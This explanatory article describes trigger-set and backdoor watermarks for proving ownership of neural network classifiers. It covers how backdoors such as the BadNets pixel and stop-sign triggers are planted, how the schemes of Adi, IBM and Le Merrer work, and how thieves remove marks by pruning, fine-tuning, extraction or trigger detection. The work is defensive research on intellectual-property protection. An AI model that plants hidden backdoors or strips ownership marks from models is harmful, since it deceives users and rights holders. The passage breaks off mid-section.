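# Backdoor and Trigger-Set Watermarks for Proving Who Owns a Neural Network

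## What a trigger-set watermark is and what it has to prove

A trigger-set watermark is a hidden mark in a neural network that lets the owner recognise a copy by querying it. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give odd, prearranged answers to a short secret list of inputs. Later the owner can send those inputs to any service that might be running a copy. A model built separately is unlikely to give those answers, so if the service returns most of them, its model was very probably derived from the owner's.

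The secret list is called the *trigger set*. Each entry pairs a *trigger input* with a *target label*, the planted answer. The *suspect model* is the model being tested, and an *independent model* is one trained without any use of the owner's model.

### Why owners want proof, and why they want it from outside

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a picture, for example, it computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable one. Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on new data, usually briefly, to adapt it to a related task.

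Training a neural network from scratch is expensive. It requires data (often proprietary), computing power and expert labour, as Li, Wang and Barni (2021) note in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*. Copying a trained network avoids nearly all of that expense. Someone can copy the weights after a leak, or get them from a customer who passes them on in breach of a licence. Someone without the weights can use *model extraction*, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reproduced a simple digit recogniser, which they had set up themselves on Amazon's prediction service, with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

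For language models, the usual term is distillation. Laboratories legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. In a September 2026 cybersecurity advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models.

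Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) put the first neural network watermark in the network's weights. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, they added a term to the training objective that pushes the weights of one layer toward a pattern encoding a chosen string of bits. To read the string, the owner averages the layer's filters into one vector, multiplies it by a secret matrix, and converts each resulting number to 0 if it is negative and 1 otherwise. Embedding a 256-bit string did not visibly reduce an image classifier's accuracy. The marked classifier got 7.97% of its test images wrong, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one.

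Uchida and colleagues had in mind model-sharing websites, where anyone can download and inspect the weights. *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) described a different case, in which a company's model leaks and the company can only send queries to an online service that may be using it. This is *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the weights. The company could check a mark in the weights only if the suspected service cooperated, so a mark that works under these conditions has to show in the model's behaviour. The same difficulty still motivates new work, such as *EmbTracker* (2026), a scheme for jointly trained language models.

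### Backdoors

Meanwhile, security researchers had described how an attacker could plant such behaviour. A *backdoor* is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only on particular inputs and differs from what the task calls for. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked what a dishonest contractor could do to a customer who outsources training. They took a standard set of handwritten digits and added copies of some training images with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They gave these copies false labels and trained an ordinary network on the mixture. Its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer who tested it only on clean images would not have noticed the backdoor. On digits with the bright pixel, it gave the false label almost every time, with an error of at most 0.09%.

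In their better-known demonstration, a network trained on American road signs learned to classify stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs, and did so for about 90% of such images. Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, but accuracy on the speed-limit signs among them fell from 88.3% to 82.9%.

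The backdoor also survived some retraining, though its effect was much weaker. Gu and colleagues took a network trained to misread any sign carrying the trigger, kept its early layers, and retrained the final layers from scratch on Swedish signs. The original network had misclassified 98% of images with the trigger. The new one classified 74.9% of clean images correctly and 61.6% of images with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. The drop was only 2.5 points for a network derived in the same way from one without a backdoor.

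A backdoor is a threat to the customer, but *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an owner plant one on purpose and use it as a watermark. The paper defines a backdoored model as one that errs on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs and departs from the planted labels on at most a share ε of the trigger set. This trigger set is a list of unrelated pictures, each of which the network has to memorize, unlike the bright pixel, which is a pattern that works on any digit.

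### Room to memorise

Networks can learn such lists because they have spare capacity. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned all 50,000 training labels without a mistake, and networks also learned labels for images of pure noise. The paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For 100 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 3,272 weights.

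This shows that a network has the capacity to memorize a trigger set, but not whether doing so harms its accuracy on the real task. A network trained only on random labels classifies new photographs with 9.78% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. A watermark requires far less memorization. If 100 arbitrarily labeled examples are added to 50,000 correctly labeled ones, they make up about 0.2% of the data, and the rest of the training still teaches the network its real task.

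Memorised labels also seem to have little influence on how a network labels other images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the images they had memorised and disagreed, with growing confidence, on images they had not seen. If planted answers behave likewise, nobody can work them out from a model's treatment of other inputs, which helps the owner keep the list secret. But the watermark may also be lost in model extraction, because someone who copies a model using only its answers to ordinary inputs may never pick up the planted ones. The number of labels a given network can memorise is also limited, since Attri and Guth found that the network has to get wider as the number of random labels grows.

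Some classifiers can't memorize a trigger set. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, tried to plant 50 triggers in a family of lightweight classifiers that represent each class by a single long vector. The simplest version adds up the training examples of each class in one pass, without correcting its errors. It gave between 3.0 and 7.7 of the 50 planted answers on average, no better than chance. Versions that correct their errors over repeated passes gave at least 47.7, as did ordinary neural networks. So a model needs a training procedure that repeatedly corrects its errors on unusual examples until it learns them.

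### Key, mark, verify

In an example modelled on the experiments of Adi and colleagues, a company uses 50,000 labelled photographs to train a classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes, including automobiles, birds and ships. Some months after the company sells the model to a few customers, a rival opens a web service that sorts pictures into the same ten classes about equally well. The company suspects that the rival copied its model, but it can prove this only if it took two steps before the sale.

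The company first made a key by collecting 100 abstract images that resemble none of the ten classes and giving each a random label. A swirl of colours might be labelled "automobile", for example. These triggers are *out-of-distribution* because they are unlike the data the model is built to handle; an *in-distribution* trigger would look like an ordinary photograph. The company also published a *commitment*, a cryptographic value that fixes the secret list of images and labels without revealing it.

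Drawing the labels at random makes them hard to guess and, as Poursiami and colleagues point out, also fixes the probability of a match by chance. If the owner draws each label uniformly from C classes and the suspect model is independent of the draw, each of its answers matches with probability 1/C, however it tends to classify strange images. With ten classes, an independent model that called every abstract image a bird would still match only about ten of the 100 labels, because only about ten of them would be "bird".

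Next the company marked the model by training it on the photographs and the trigger set together. An owner can do this when first training a model or by fine-tuning a finished one. A hundred trigger images could easily have too little effect among 50,000 photographs, so owners repeat them. Poursiami and colleagues repeat theirs until triggers amount to 1% of the ordinary examples, which here means five copies of each. The company checked that accuracy on ordinary photographs had held up and that *trigger recall*, the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the planted answer, was at or near 100%.

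Once the company suspects a rival, it sends the 100 images to the rival's service and counts how many planted answers come back. An untouched copy should return nearly all of them and an independent model about ten; in Adi and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 100 and seven. A copy that the rival has altered may return any number in between. Adi and colleagues' formal procedure accepts the claim only if the planted labels differ from the true ones, the list agrees with the published commitment, and the suspect model gives the planted answer on all but a small share of the list.

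### What the scheme has to guarantee

*Fidelity* is how little the mark changes the model's performance on its real task. A watermarked photograph has to look the same as the original, but people don't view a network's weights, so Uchida and colleagues judge fidelity by task performance alone. Le Merrer and colleagues state a stricter ideal, that the marked model should give the same answer as the unmarked one on every input outside the key. In practice, researchers mostly compare average test accuracy, a looser standard that can miss losses like those on the speed-limit signs.

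*Persistence* is how well the planted answers last when the model is changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists methods an opponent could use, including pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing weights less precisely), fine-tuning, distillation and wrapping the model in extra prompts.

No watermark can survive everything, since a thief can always wreck the model or train a new one from scratch. Adi and colleagues therefore define persistence by how long removal takes. Roughly, a mark is persistent if any method that removes it in a given time and leaves an accurate model could have produced an accurate model in that time from any starting point, so stealing the model saved the thief no time. They prove that the watermark is hard to remove in this sense if the backdoor is, but only experiments can show whether backdoors in real networks are that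 hard to remove.

The scheme must also produce few false positives, meaning independent models that pass the test. Le Merrer and colleagues noticed that this requirement and persistence contradict each other if taken literally. A slightly altered copy should still match the whole key, but it is also a different model, and every different model should fail somewhere on the key. They therefore counted mismatches and tolerated some. In the ten-class case, an independent model should miss about 90 of the 100 answers and a lightly altered copy only a few, so the owner sets a threshold between the two.

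A claim can be false even when the count is high, because anyone can send 100 strange pictures to somebody else's model, write down the answers, and present them as a trigger set planted long ago. A scheme that resists forged claims must prevent this, and the commitment serves that purpose. The scheme must also prevent an impostor who has seen the published commitment, but does not know the secret behind it, from posing as the owner.

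The key has to stay secret until the test, and it may work only once, because after the rival has seen the 100 images, it can retrain its copy to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues consider this acceptable where a trusted judge examines the evidence, and they sketch a more elaborate protocol for public verification. Le Merrer and colleagues also want to prevent outsiders from telling whether a model carries a mark at all.

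The founding papers use different names for these properties:

| Property | Uchida and colleagues | Le Merrer and colleagues | Adi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | fidelity | loyal | functionality-preserving |
| Persistence | robustness | robust | unremovability |
| Few false positives | – | effective | non-trivial ownership |
| Resistance to forged claims | – | – | non-trivial ownership, unforgeability |
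| Secrecy | security | secure | private verifiability |

### One bit of news or a message

The company's test has two possible results, mark present or mark absent. A mark that gives only these results is a *zero-bit watermark*. A *multi-bit watermark* also carries a message that the owner can read, such as a signature. Li and colleagues explain the name "zero-bit" by counting outcomes. A detector for N-bit messages can report any of 2^N messages or no mark, so it has two possible results when N is zero. The 256-bit string of Uchida and colleagues was a multi-bit mark, and they suggested giving each customer's copy its own string so that the owner could tell who had leaked a model. A zero-bit mark shared by all copies cannot do that. But a longer message uses more of the spare capacity that fidelity and persistence also depend on, and according to *EmbTracker* most black-box schemes remain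 zero-bit.

### Marking a model, marking its output

The word "watermark" also covers techniques that mark a model's output, such as a statistical pattern in generated text that shows a machine wrote it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) distinguishes text watermarks, which help identify generated text, from ownership marks, which help establish that a suspect service derives from a protected model. The photograph classifier illustrates the difference because it returns only one of ten class names, and a single word such as "bird" has no room for a mark.

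The terms used for language models have also shifted. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) classifies planted question-and-answer pairs as "invasive fingerprinting" and treats "model watermarking" as another name for it. Intrinsic fingerprinting instead relies on traits the model already has. An owner whose unmarked model has already leaked can only use intrinsic fingerprinting, because planted answers have to be in the model before it is copied.

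Sometimes those traits are enough. In 2024 the Chinese firm ModelBest accused a Stanford project of copying one of its models. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the Stanford model could read ancient bamboo-slip characters that ModelBest's team had spent months scanning and labelling and had never published, and it made the same mistakes on them as ModelBest's model. ModelBest happened to have private inputs on which its model gave peculiar answers, though it hadn't planted that behaviour. A trigger set provides such inputs and answers by design.

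## The first schemes, 2017 to 2019

Three groups published the schemes that later trigger-set watermarks build on. Le Merrer and colleagues posted theirs in 2017 and were still revising it in 2019. A team at IBM and Adi and colleagues presented theirs at security conferences in 2018. The groups differed on which pictures to use as triggers and whether to train the model to label them correctly or incorrectly.

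### Frontier stitching

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. The borders between these regions, called decision frontiers, are in slightly different places in two networks trained for the same task. Le Merrer and colleagues mark a network by moving its frontiers a little around a few secret images.

Le Merrer and colleagues chose this method after rejecting two simpler keys. Ordinary training images with their correct labels would not identify the model, since every accurate classifier gives the same answers. Arbitrary images with changed labels could identify it, but they expected these to damage the model, because changing the answer on an image far from any frontier means moving the frontier a long way. They therefore used images close to a frontier, where a small adjustment is enough to change the answer.

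Adversarial examples are a ready source of such images. These are pictures altered very slightly, but in just the way that makes a network misclassify them. The *fast gradient sign method* makes one from an image x with correct label y:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that training reduces, and θ is the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the error. The method shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the error, which pushes the image toward another class.

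To build and embed a key of ℓ images, the owner does the following:

1. Alter a large number of images in this way, keeping the correct label of each.
2. Pick altered images at random. If the network classified the original correctly and gets the altered version wrong, the image is a "true adversary". If it gets both right, the image is a "false adversary".
3. Continue until the key holds ℓ/2 of each.
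4. Fine-tune the network on the key, with the correct labels, until it classifies every image in it correctly.

A four-image key in the paper contains two true adversaries, an altered 2 and an altered 1 that the network had classified as 9 and 8, and two false adversaries, an altered 9 and an altered 8 that it still classified correctly. The false adversaries limit the damage to the network, which could otherwise correct its mistake on the 2 by pushing the frontier deep into the region for 9. The owner has to choose ε carefully, because a large value produces almost only true adversaries and a small one almost only false ones.

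Frontier stitching plants correct answers, such as labeling an altered 2 as a "2", so strictly speaking it does not plant a backdoor. Correct answers are good for the model's users but a problem for its owner, because an independent model can match the key just by being hard to fool. The formal procedure of Adi and colleagues requires the planted labels to be wrong, so it would reject such a key.

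Le Merrer and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They marked a plain network with two hidden layers, a convolutional network (the usual design for images) and a recurrent network (a design for sequences), all more than 98% accurate. Each received 30 different keys. The plain network lost an average of 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with 20-image keys and 0.8 points with 100-image keys, and the recurrent network lost almost nothing. These averages exclude keys that the researchers discarded because they took too many rounds of training to embed.

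Some unmarked networks passed the test when ε was 0.025 or 0.1, but none did when it was 0.5. The significance test was lenient, accepting a model that got as many as 42 of the 100 answers wrong.

That leniency helped the mark survive changes to the model. Deleting the smallest 75% of the convolutional network's weights erased only 3.6 of the 100 answers on average. Fine-tuning on 1,000 fresh adversarial images erased more, between 18 and 37 depending on the network, but the plain and convolutional networks still passed the test every time, and the recurrent one passed in 88% of trials. But two attacks defeated the mark without ruining the model. Deleting half of the recurrent network's weights erased about 60 answers and left the network 98.7% accurate. Compressing the plain network by 75%, using a method that approximates its tables of weights with fewer numbers, erased about 48 answers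 and left it 95.3% accurate.

Le Merrer and colleagues argued that uncertainty would still deter thieves, because someone without the key cannot tell whether an attack has worked, and each further attempt degrades the model. But deleting half of the recurrent network's weights lowered its accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so a thief could do that as a precaution without knowing whether the model had a watermark.

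The owner can run the test cheaply. At the January 2018 price of ten cents per thousand requests on Amazon's prediction service, checking a 100-image key would have cost one cent.

### IBM's logos, noise and unrelated pictures

The IBM researchers planted wrong answers, as an attacker would. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), they proposed three ways of making trigger inputs. IBM also patented the scheme, and the patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), spells out each of them for a classifier that recognises automobiles and airplanes among other things:

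- A *content* key adds something meaningful to training images, such as the word "TEST" printed across photographs of automobiles.
- A *noise* key adds random speckle to the same photographs, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve).
- An *unrelated* key uses pictures that have nothing to do with the task, such as a handwritten "1".

All of these trigger inputs get the same target label, "airplane". For a content or noise key, the embedding algorithm follows the *BadNets* method and trains the network on ordinary automobiles together with copies that carry the trigger and the false label. The originals keep the label "automobile", so the network has to learn to label an automobile "airplane" only when it carries the trigger.

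The network therefore learns a rule, whereas Adi and colleagues' network has to learn a list. The owner can make new trigger inputs at any time by printing the logo on new photographs. The owner can also run a control, which the IBM patent includes among its claims, by submitting a photograph of an automobile without the logo and checking that the service labels it "automobile". If the service labels automobiles as airplanes only when "TEST" appears on the picture, the result is hard to explain as a coincidence. The drawback is that anyone who sees one trigger input and its label may be able to guess the rule.

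The argument is weaker for the unrelated key, although according to the patent a single query is enough to detect a copy. An independent classifier has to assign a handwritten "1" to one of its classes, and that class could happen to be "airplane". If so, it will probably label other handwritten 1s "airplane" too, so a hundred matches may be little more than one coincidence repeated. Random labels remove this problem.

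The patent leaves open whether a network trained with noise keys will memorise the specific noise pattern it saw in training or respond to any Gaussian noise. If it responds to any noise of this kind, an ordinary user with a grainy photograph of a car might trigger the watermark by accident.

The IBM researchers report that their method verified ownership of 100% of marked models on two image benchmarks without affecting accuracy on normal inputs. They also report that the marks withstood fine-tuning, pruning and model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct training inputs and might reveal the trigger. However, they did not say how many matches should count as proof. Chen, Rouhani and colleagues had to set their own threshold of 80% when they re-implemented the scheme for *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018). The perfect score shows that marked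 models respond to their triggers, but without a threshold it is unclear how to judge an altered copy that responds to only some of them.

### A hundred abstract pictures

Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images with random labels. No rule connects the images, so someone who learns part of the set learns nothing about the rest. The team's protocol for proving ownership in public required this property.

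Training processes images in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to every batch of 100 photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so each pass through the data has 500 batches. Each trigger therefore appears about ten times per pass and about 600 times over the 60 passes of training. They also tried adding four or eight trigger images, but two worked best. They suspect the cause is *batch normalisation*, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current batch. Adding more of the abstract trigger images makes those averages depend more on the triggers, and training takes longer to settle.

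Adi and colleagues compared marking a network while training it from scratch with marking one that was already trained, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also marked a network from scratch on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. All the networks were ResNet-18s, a standard image classifier with 18 layers.

| Data | Model | Test accuracy | Trigger recall |
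|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | marked from scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | marked from scratch | 66.51% | 100% |

Every marked network learned the whole list, and accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. The paper gives one figure per case and no spread over repeated runs, so the small gain on CIFAR-10 is not evidence that marking improves a model. Recall in the unmarked networks falls as the number of classes rises, as expected if they match the list only by chance.

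These results also differ from what Le Merrer and colleagues feared, which was that arbitrary labels would damage a model. The training data probably explains the difference. The last step of frontier stitching trains on the key alone, whereas ordinary photographs make up 98% of each batch in Adi and colleagues' scheme.

### Four ways to fine-tune a stolen copy

Adi and colleagues then asked whether a thief could remove the mark by further training. They concentrated on fine-tuning because it is common and needs less data and computing power than training a new model. The network's last layer, called the output layer, turns its internal description of an image into a score for each class. In the four tests, the thief either keeps this layer or replaces its weights with random ones, then trains either that layer alone or the whole network. Replacing the weights and training the whole network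 is the harshest combination.

In the tests, the thief had as many training images as the owner and made as many passes through them. But the tests were mild in one respect, because they kept the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, at its final value from the original training. On the CIFAR datasets, the rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 20 passes to 0.001, the rate the thief used. A higher rate would have changed the weights more, at some risk to the model's accuracy.

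Networks watermarked from the start of training kept roughly the same trigger recall under all four procedures. Networks watermarked after training did no better in any test and much worse in some. The largest loss came on CIFAR-100, when the thief replaced the output layer and retrained the whole network. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost the same for both kinds of network.

A planted answer can survive the replacement of the output layer, even though the new layer starts from random weights and is trained only on ordinary photographs, never on triggers. This is probably because the earlier layers have come to represent the abstract picture labelled "automobile" much as they represent real automobiles. Any output layer that learns to recognise automobiles from those representations will then give the planted answer too. Adi and colleagues similarly suggest that the network stores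 the trigger set "close to the training data distribution".

This would also explain the advantage of marking from scratch. A network trained on the triggers from the first batch develops its internal descriptions with the triggers included. A finished network already has good descriptions of photographs, and it can fit the triggers with small adjustments that later training on photographs tends to undo. This is an interpretation, since the paper does not examine the internal descriptions directly. An owner who wants the more durable mark has to decide on it before paying for the training run, because adding it afterwards would mean paying for another. Adi and colleagues also relied on the difference between the two methods in a test of ownership piracy, since a pirate who wants to add a second trigger set can only mark a finished model.

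### Moving the model to another task

A thief may also retrain a stolen network for a different task. Adi and colleagues tested this with networks that had been watermarked while being trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave each network a new output layer and trained it for another 20 passes on STL-10, another set of labelled photographs. The CIFAR-10 network reached 81.87% accuracy on the new task and still gave 72% of the planted answers. The CIFAR-100 network reached 77.3% and gave 62%.

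On ImageNet, further training on the same data left trigger recall at 100%. Adapting the ImageNet network to CIFAR-10 produced a classifier with 90.53% accuracy and cut recall to 24%. The planted label was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 52% of the triggers. With 1,000 possible labels, 24 matches out of 100 are far more than chance would produce, but they would fail the paper's formal procedure, which allows only a small share of misses. Whether such a result supports an ownership claim therefore depends on where the owner sets the threshold. Adi and colleagues left open how far a model can change before it stops being the owner's.

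A more serious problem with using these numbers in a dispute is that a network adapted to a new task has a new set of classes, so it may be unable to output the planted labels at all. A classifier with CIFAR-10's ten classes cannot output one of ImageNet's thousand. Adi and colleagues dealt with this by saving the original output layer and reattaching it to the adapted network before testing. An owner can do that only with access to the suspect model's internals. With black-box access, the owner sees only the new layer's outputs, so the recall figures for transferred networks do not apply. The figures do show that traces of the mark remain in the earlier layers, which could help an owner who obtains the weights, for instance through a court order.

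### The schemes side by side

In November 2018 Chen and colleagues re-implemented all three schemes with keys of 20 images and ran them on the same networks. Some of them had a stake in the result because they had designed a competing scheme, DeepSigns, which the group concluded was the best overall. Their comparison extended the tests of frontier stitching beyond handwritten digits. The table gives test accuracy before and after marking, and the IBM figures are averages over the three kinds of key.

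| Network | Frontier stitching | IBM | Adi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain network | 98.54% → 98.24% | 98.54% → 98.51% | 98.54% → 97.48% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.60% → 77.03% | 78.47% → 77.53% | 80.60% → 80.18% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 91.42% → 77.0% | 91.42% → 91.65% | 91.42% → 91.36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.73% → 74.73% | 74.73% → 74.09% | 74.73% → 74.73% |

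Frontier stitching lowered the wide residual network's accuracy by more than 14 percentage points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training on only 20 adversarial images, whereas the other schemes mix their keys with ordinary training data. That cannot fully explain the drop, because the same procedure did not harm the ImageNet network, but it suggests an easy fix, which is to mix ordinary training data with the adversarial images.

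Frontier stitching was also the only one of the schemes to detect watermarks in unmarked models. Chen and colleagues attribute these false positives to its adversarial images, which tend to affect other networks in the same way as the one they were made for. Adi and colleagues had earlier pointed out that nobody knew under what conditions adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Mixing in ordinary data would not prevent the false positives, because they come from the key itself.

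All the schemes were zero-bit watermarks for image classifiers and could work with a service that returned only a class name. They embedded the mark by ordinary training on a small set of extra examples, without changing the network's design.

Their tests left large gaps. Le Merrer and colleagues compressed their networks but did not adapt them to a new task, and they warned that a watermark made from adversarial examples might not survive that adaptation. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned their networks but did not prune them. When Chen and colleagues pruned a CIFAR-10 network, the detection rate was zero for Adi and colleagues' watermark, frontier stitching and IBM's content key.

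Adi and colleagues also did not test their scheme against a thief who knows how it works and tries to find the triggers, although their formal definition of security allows for one. *On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks* (2024) argues from information theory that out-of-distribution triggers, such as abstract pictures, are inherently vulnerable to an attacker who has the model's weights.

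The largest omission was model extraction. Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme and the others all assumed the thief had an exact copy of the marked network. None of these experiments measured how many of the planted answers an extracted model would give.

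## Choosing the trigger inputs: unlike or like the model's ordinary data

Owners have tried abstract pictures, printed logos, noise and adversarial examples as triggers. These differ mainly in how closely they resemble the model's ordinary inputs. The resemblance affects how much the watermark disturbs the model, how easily a thief can recognise the owner's queries, and whether an extracted model learns the planted answers.

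An out-of-distribution trigger, such as an abstract picture, has no correct class, so the owner can assign it any label with little loss of accuracy, and an independent model will rarely give the same label by chance. But the operator of a suspect service may notice a hundred abstract pictures arriving and return random answers. An in-distribution trigger, such as a photograph of a horse labeled "dog", looks like an ordinary customer's query. However, the classifier has to give a wrong answer for an image that resembles ones it needs to get right, and an independent model may also mistake the horse for a dog.

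### Why distance helps against retraining and hurts in extraction

The lightweight classifiers of Poursiami and colleagues assign an input to the class whose long vector points in the most similar direction. The researchers trained marked models further on new ordinary data. In the versions that correct their errors, this turned the class vectors by 2 to 24 degrees, but the models still gave at least 42 of the 50 planted answers on average. According to the researchers, most of the planted answers survive because ordinary data moves the vectors only along directions that ordinary inputs use, and the triggers lie at nearly right angles to those directions.

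The same separation keeps the watermark from carrying over to a copy made by model extraction. Poursiami and colleagues trained fresh models on the marked models' answers to ordinary inputs, and the copies gave the planted answers about as often as chance would. Ordinary neural networks did no better. For example, suppose a model computes 3a + 7b, and every query has b = 0. A copy trained on the answers can learn the 3 but gets no information about the 7, so it can't reproduce an answer planted where a = 0.

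In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for linear models and propose a way to measure the separation in real networks. At each layer, they compare the network's internal representations of triggers and ordinary inputs using cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors pointing the same way. They take the lowest value across the layers, arguing that a gap at any one layer is enough to keep the planted answers out of the copy. Their scheme assigns varied pictures from outside the task to one synthetic class and trains the network to represent them more like ordinary data. Extracted models gave at least 70% of the planted answers, even after an attempt to remove the mark. An out-of-distribution trigger can therefore survive extraction, but only if the owner changes how the network represents it.

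Ordinary training can sometimes restore a weakened watermark. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, weakened the marks in CIFAR-10 classifiers by fine-tuning, then retrained the classifiers on the owner's original photographs without any triggers. Trigger recall rose again, most clearly when the triggers were unrelated pictures of house numbers. It rose least, and sometimes fell, when the triggers were photographs with printed text. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a lightly fine-tuned network is still close to weights that fit both the original photographs and the triggers, so retraining on the photographs moves it back toward those weights. An owner could use this method only if the suspect service lets customers fine-tune its model, or if a neutral party does the retraining. The method did not work on extracted models.

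A similar trade-off appears in text-to-image models. According to *Cert-LAS* (2026), odd triggers such as rare words survive fine-tuning better than triggers built from familiar concepts, but are harder to keep secret.

### Triggers computed from a secret key

An owner can compute out-of-distribution triggers instead of collecting them. In Poursiami and colleagues' scheme, a secret key determines the whole trigger set, so the owner can store only the key and regenerate the triggers when needed. The key produces two-valued geometric patterns for image classifiers, and lists of random numbers between −1 and 1 for speech and motion-sensor data. It also determines a random label for each trigger.

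The owner then has to decide how often the model will see each trigger in training. Poursiami and colleagues define the *exposure ratio* ρ as the number of trigger examples, counting repeats, divided by the number of ordinary examples. With K triggers and N ordinary examples, each trigger appears R times:

R = max(1, ⌈ρN/K⌉)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For handwritten digits, the owner had 43,200 ordinary examples. An exposure ratio of 1% gives 432 trigger examples, or 8.64 for each of the 50 triggers, so each trigger appears nine times.

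At this ratio, the classifiers that correct their errors lost at most 0.58 percentage points of accuracy on average. The single-pass classifier, which had failed to learn the triggers, needed far more repetition. It passed the ownership test with little loss of accuracy at 7.5% exposure on spoken letters and 15% on digits. On motion-sensor data it needed 25% and lost substantial accuracy, and on pictures of clothing it failed the stricter version of the test even at 50%. More copies of a trigger strengthen its planted answer, but in this classifier they also interfere with everything else the class vectors store.

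*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates a chain of triggers from a secret key using a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Applying F to the key gives the trigger B_L, applying it again gives B_(L−1), and so on down to B_1. An owner can reveal B_1 in one dispute and keep the others for later, because nobody can work back from B_1 to B_2. When the owner reveals B_2, anyone can check that applying F to it gives B_1. This eases the problem that a trigger set may work only once. The target labels come from the owner's digital signature. Choi and colleagues report that their models learned 100% of the planted answers with little effect on accuracy. But the triggers look like random noise, so a service that screens its queries could easily reject them.

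### A logo hidden in an ordinary photograph

To get past such screening, Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, made triggers that people cannot tell from ordinary images. They trained an encoder, a small network that takes a photograph and the owner's logo and produces a nearly identical photograph. Training the encoder reduces a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the difference between the two photographs, pixel by pixel (weight 3);
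- the difference in their visual structure (weight 5);
- how easily a second network, the discriminator, can tell that the encoder made the new photograph (weight 0.1);
- how far the owner's classifier is from giving the planted label (weight 0.01).

Li and Zhang trained the encoder, discriminator and classifier together. They made triggers from 1% of the training images, gave each trigger a random label, and trained the classifier on 20 triggers for every 100 ordinary images. The original photographs kept their correct labels, so the classifier had to learn to respond to a difference that people can't see.

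Across 15 networks for digits and small photographs, marking lowered accuracy by up to 0.66 percentage points. Trigger recall was above 90% and as high as 100%, while unmarked networks gave 9% to 13% of the planted answers. Recall is lower than for abstract pictures because a faint difference is harder to learn. Li and Zhang describe the size of the difference as the owner's choice, since a larger one would be easier for both the classifier and a thief to detect.

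Li and Zhang tested secrecy by building detectors, as a thief might. They trained each detector on a tenth of the ordinary training images and an equal number of triggers. They scored it by the area under its detection curve, which is the probability that it rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary image, so guessing scores 0.5. A small detector scored about 0.5 on the encoder's triggers and above 0.94 on earlier designs, including logos, noise and abstract pictures. A stronger detector, built on a trained image classifier, scored 0.65 on the encoder's triggers and 0.98 on the earlier designs. The encoder's triggers were much harder to detect, but a thief with the stronger detector could still do somewhat better than guessing.

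### An outside class with its own label

In *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class*, Sun, Xue and colleagues (2021) used natural pictures from outside the task. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they chose 100 photographs of apples, which belong to none of its ten classes. They added an eleventh class to the network and gave every apple that label. For a classifier of clothing pictures, they did the same with 100 handwritten zeros.

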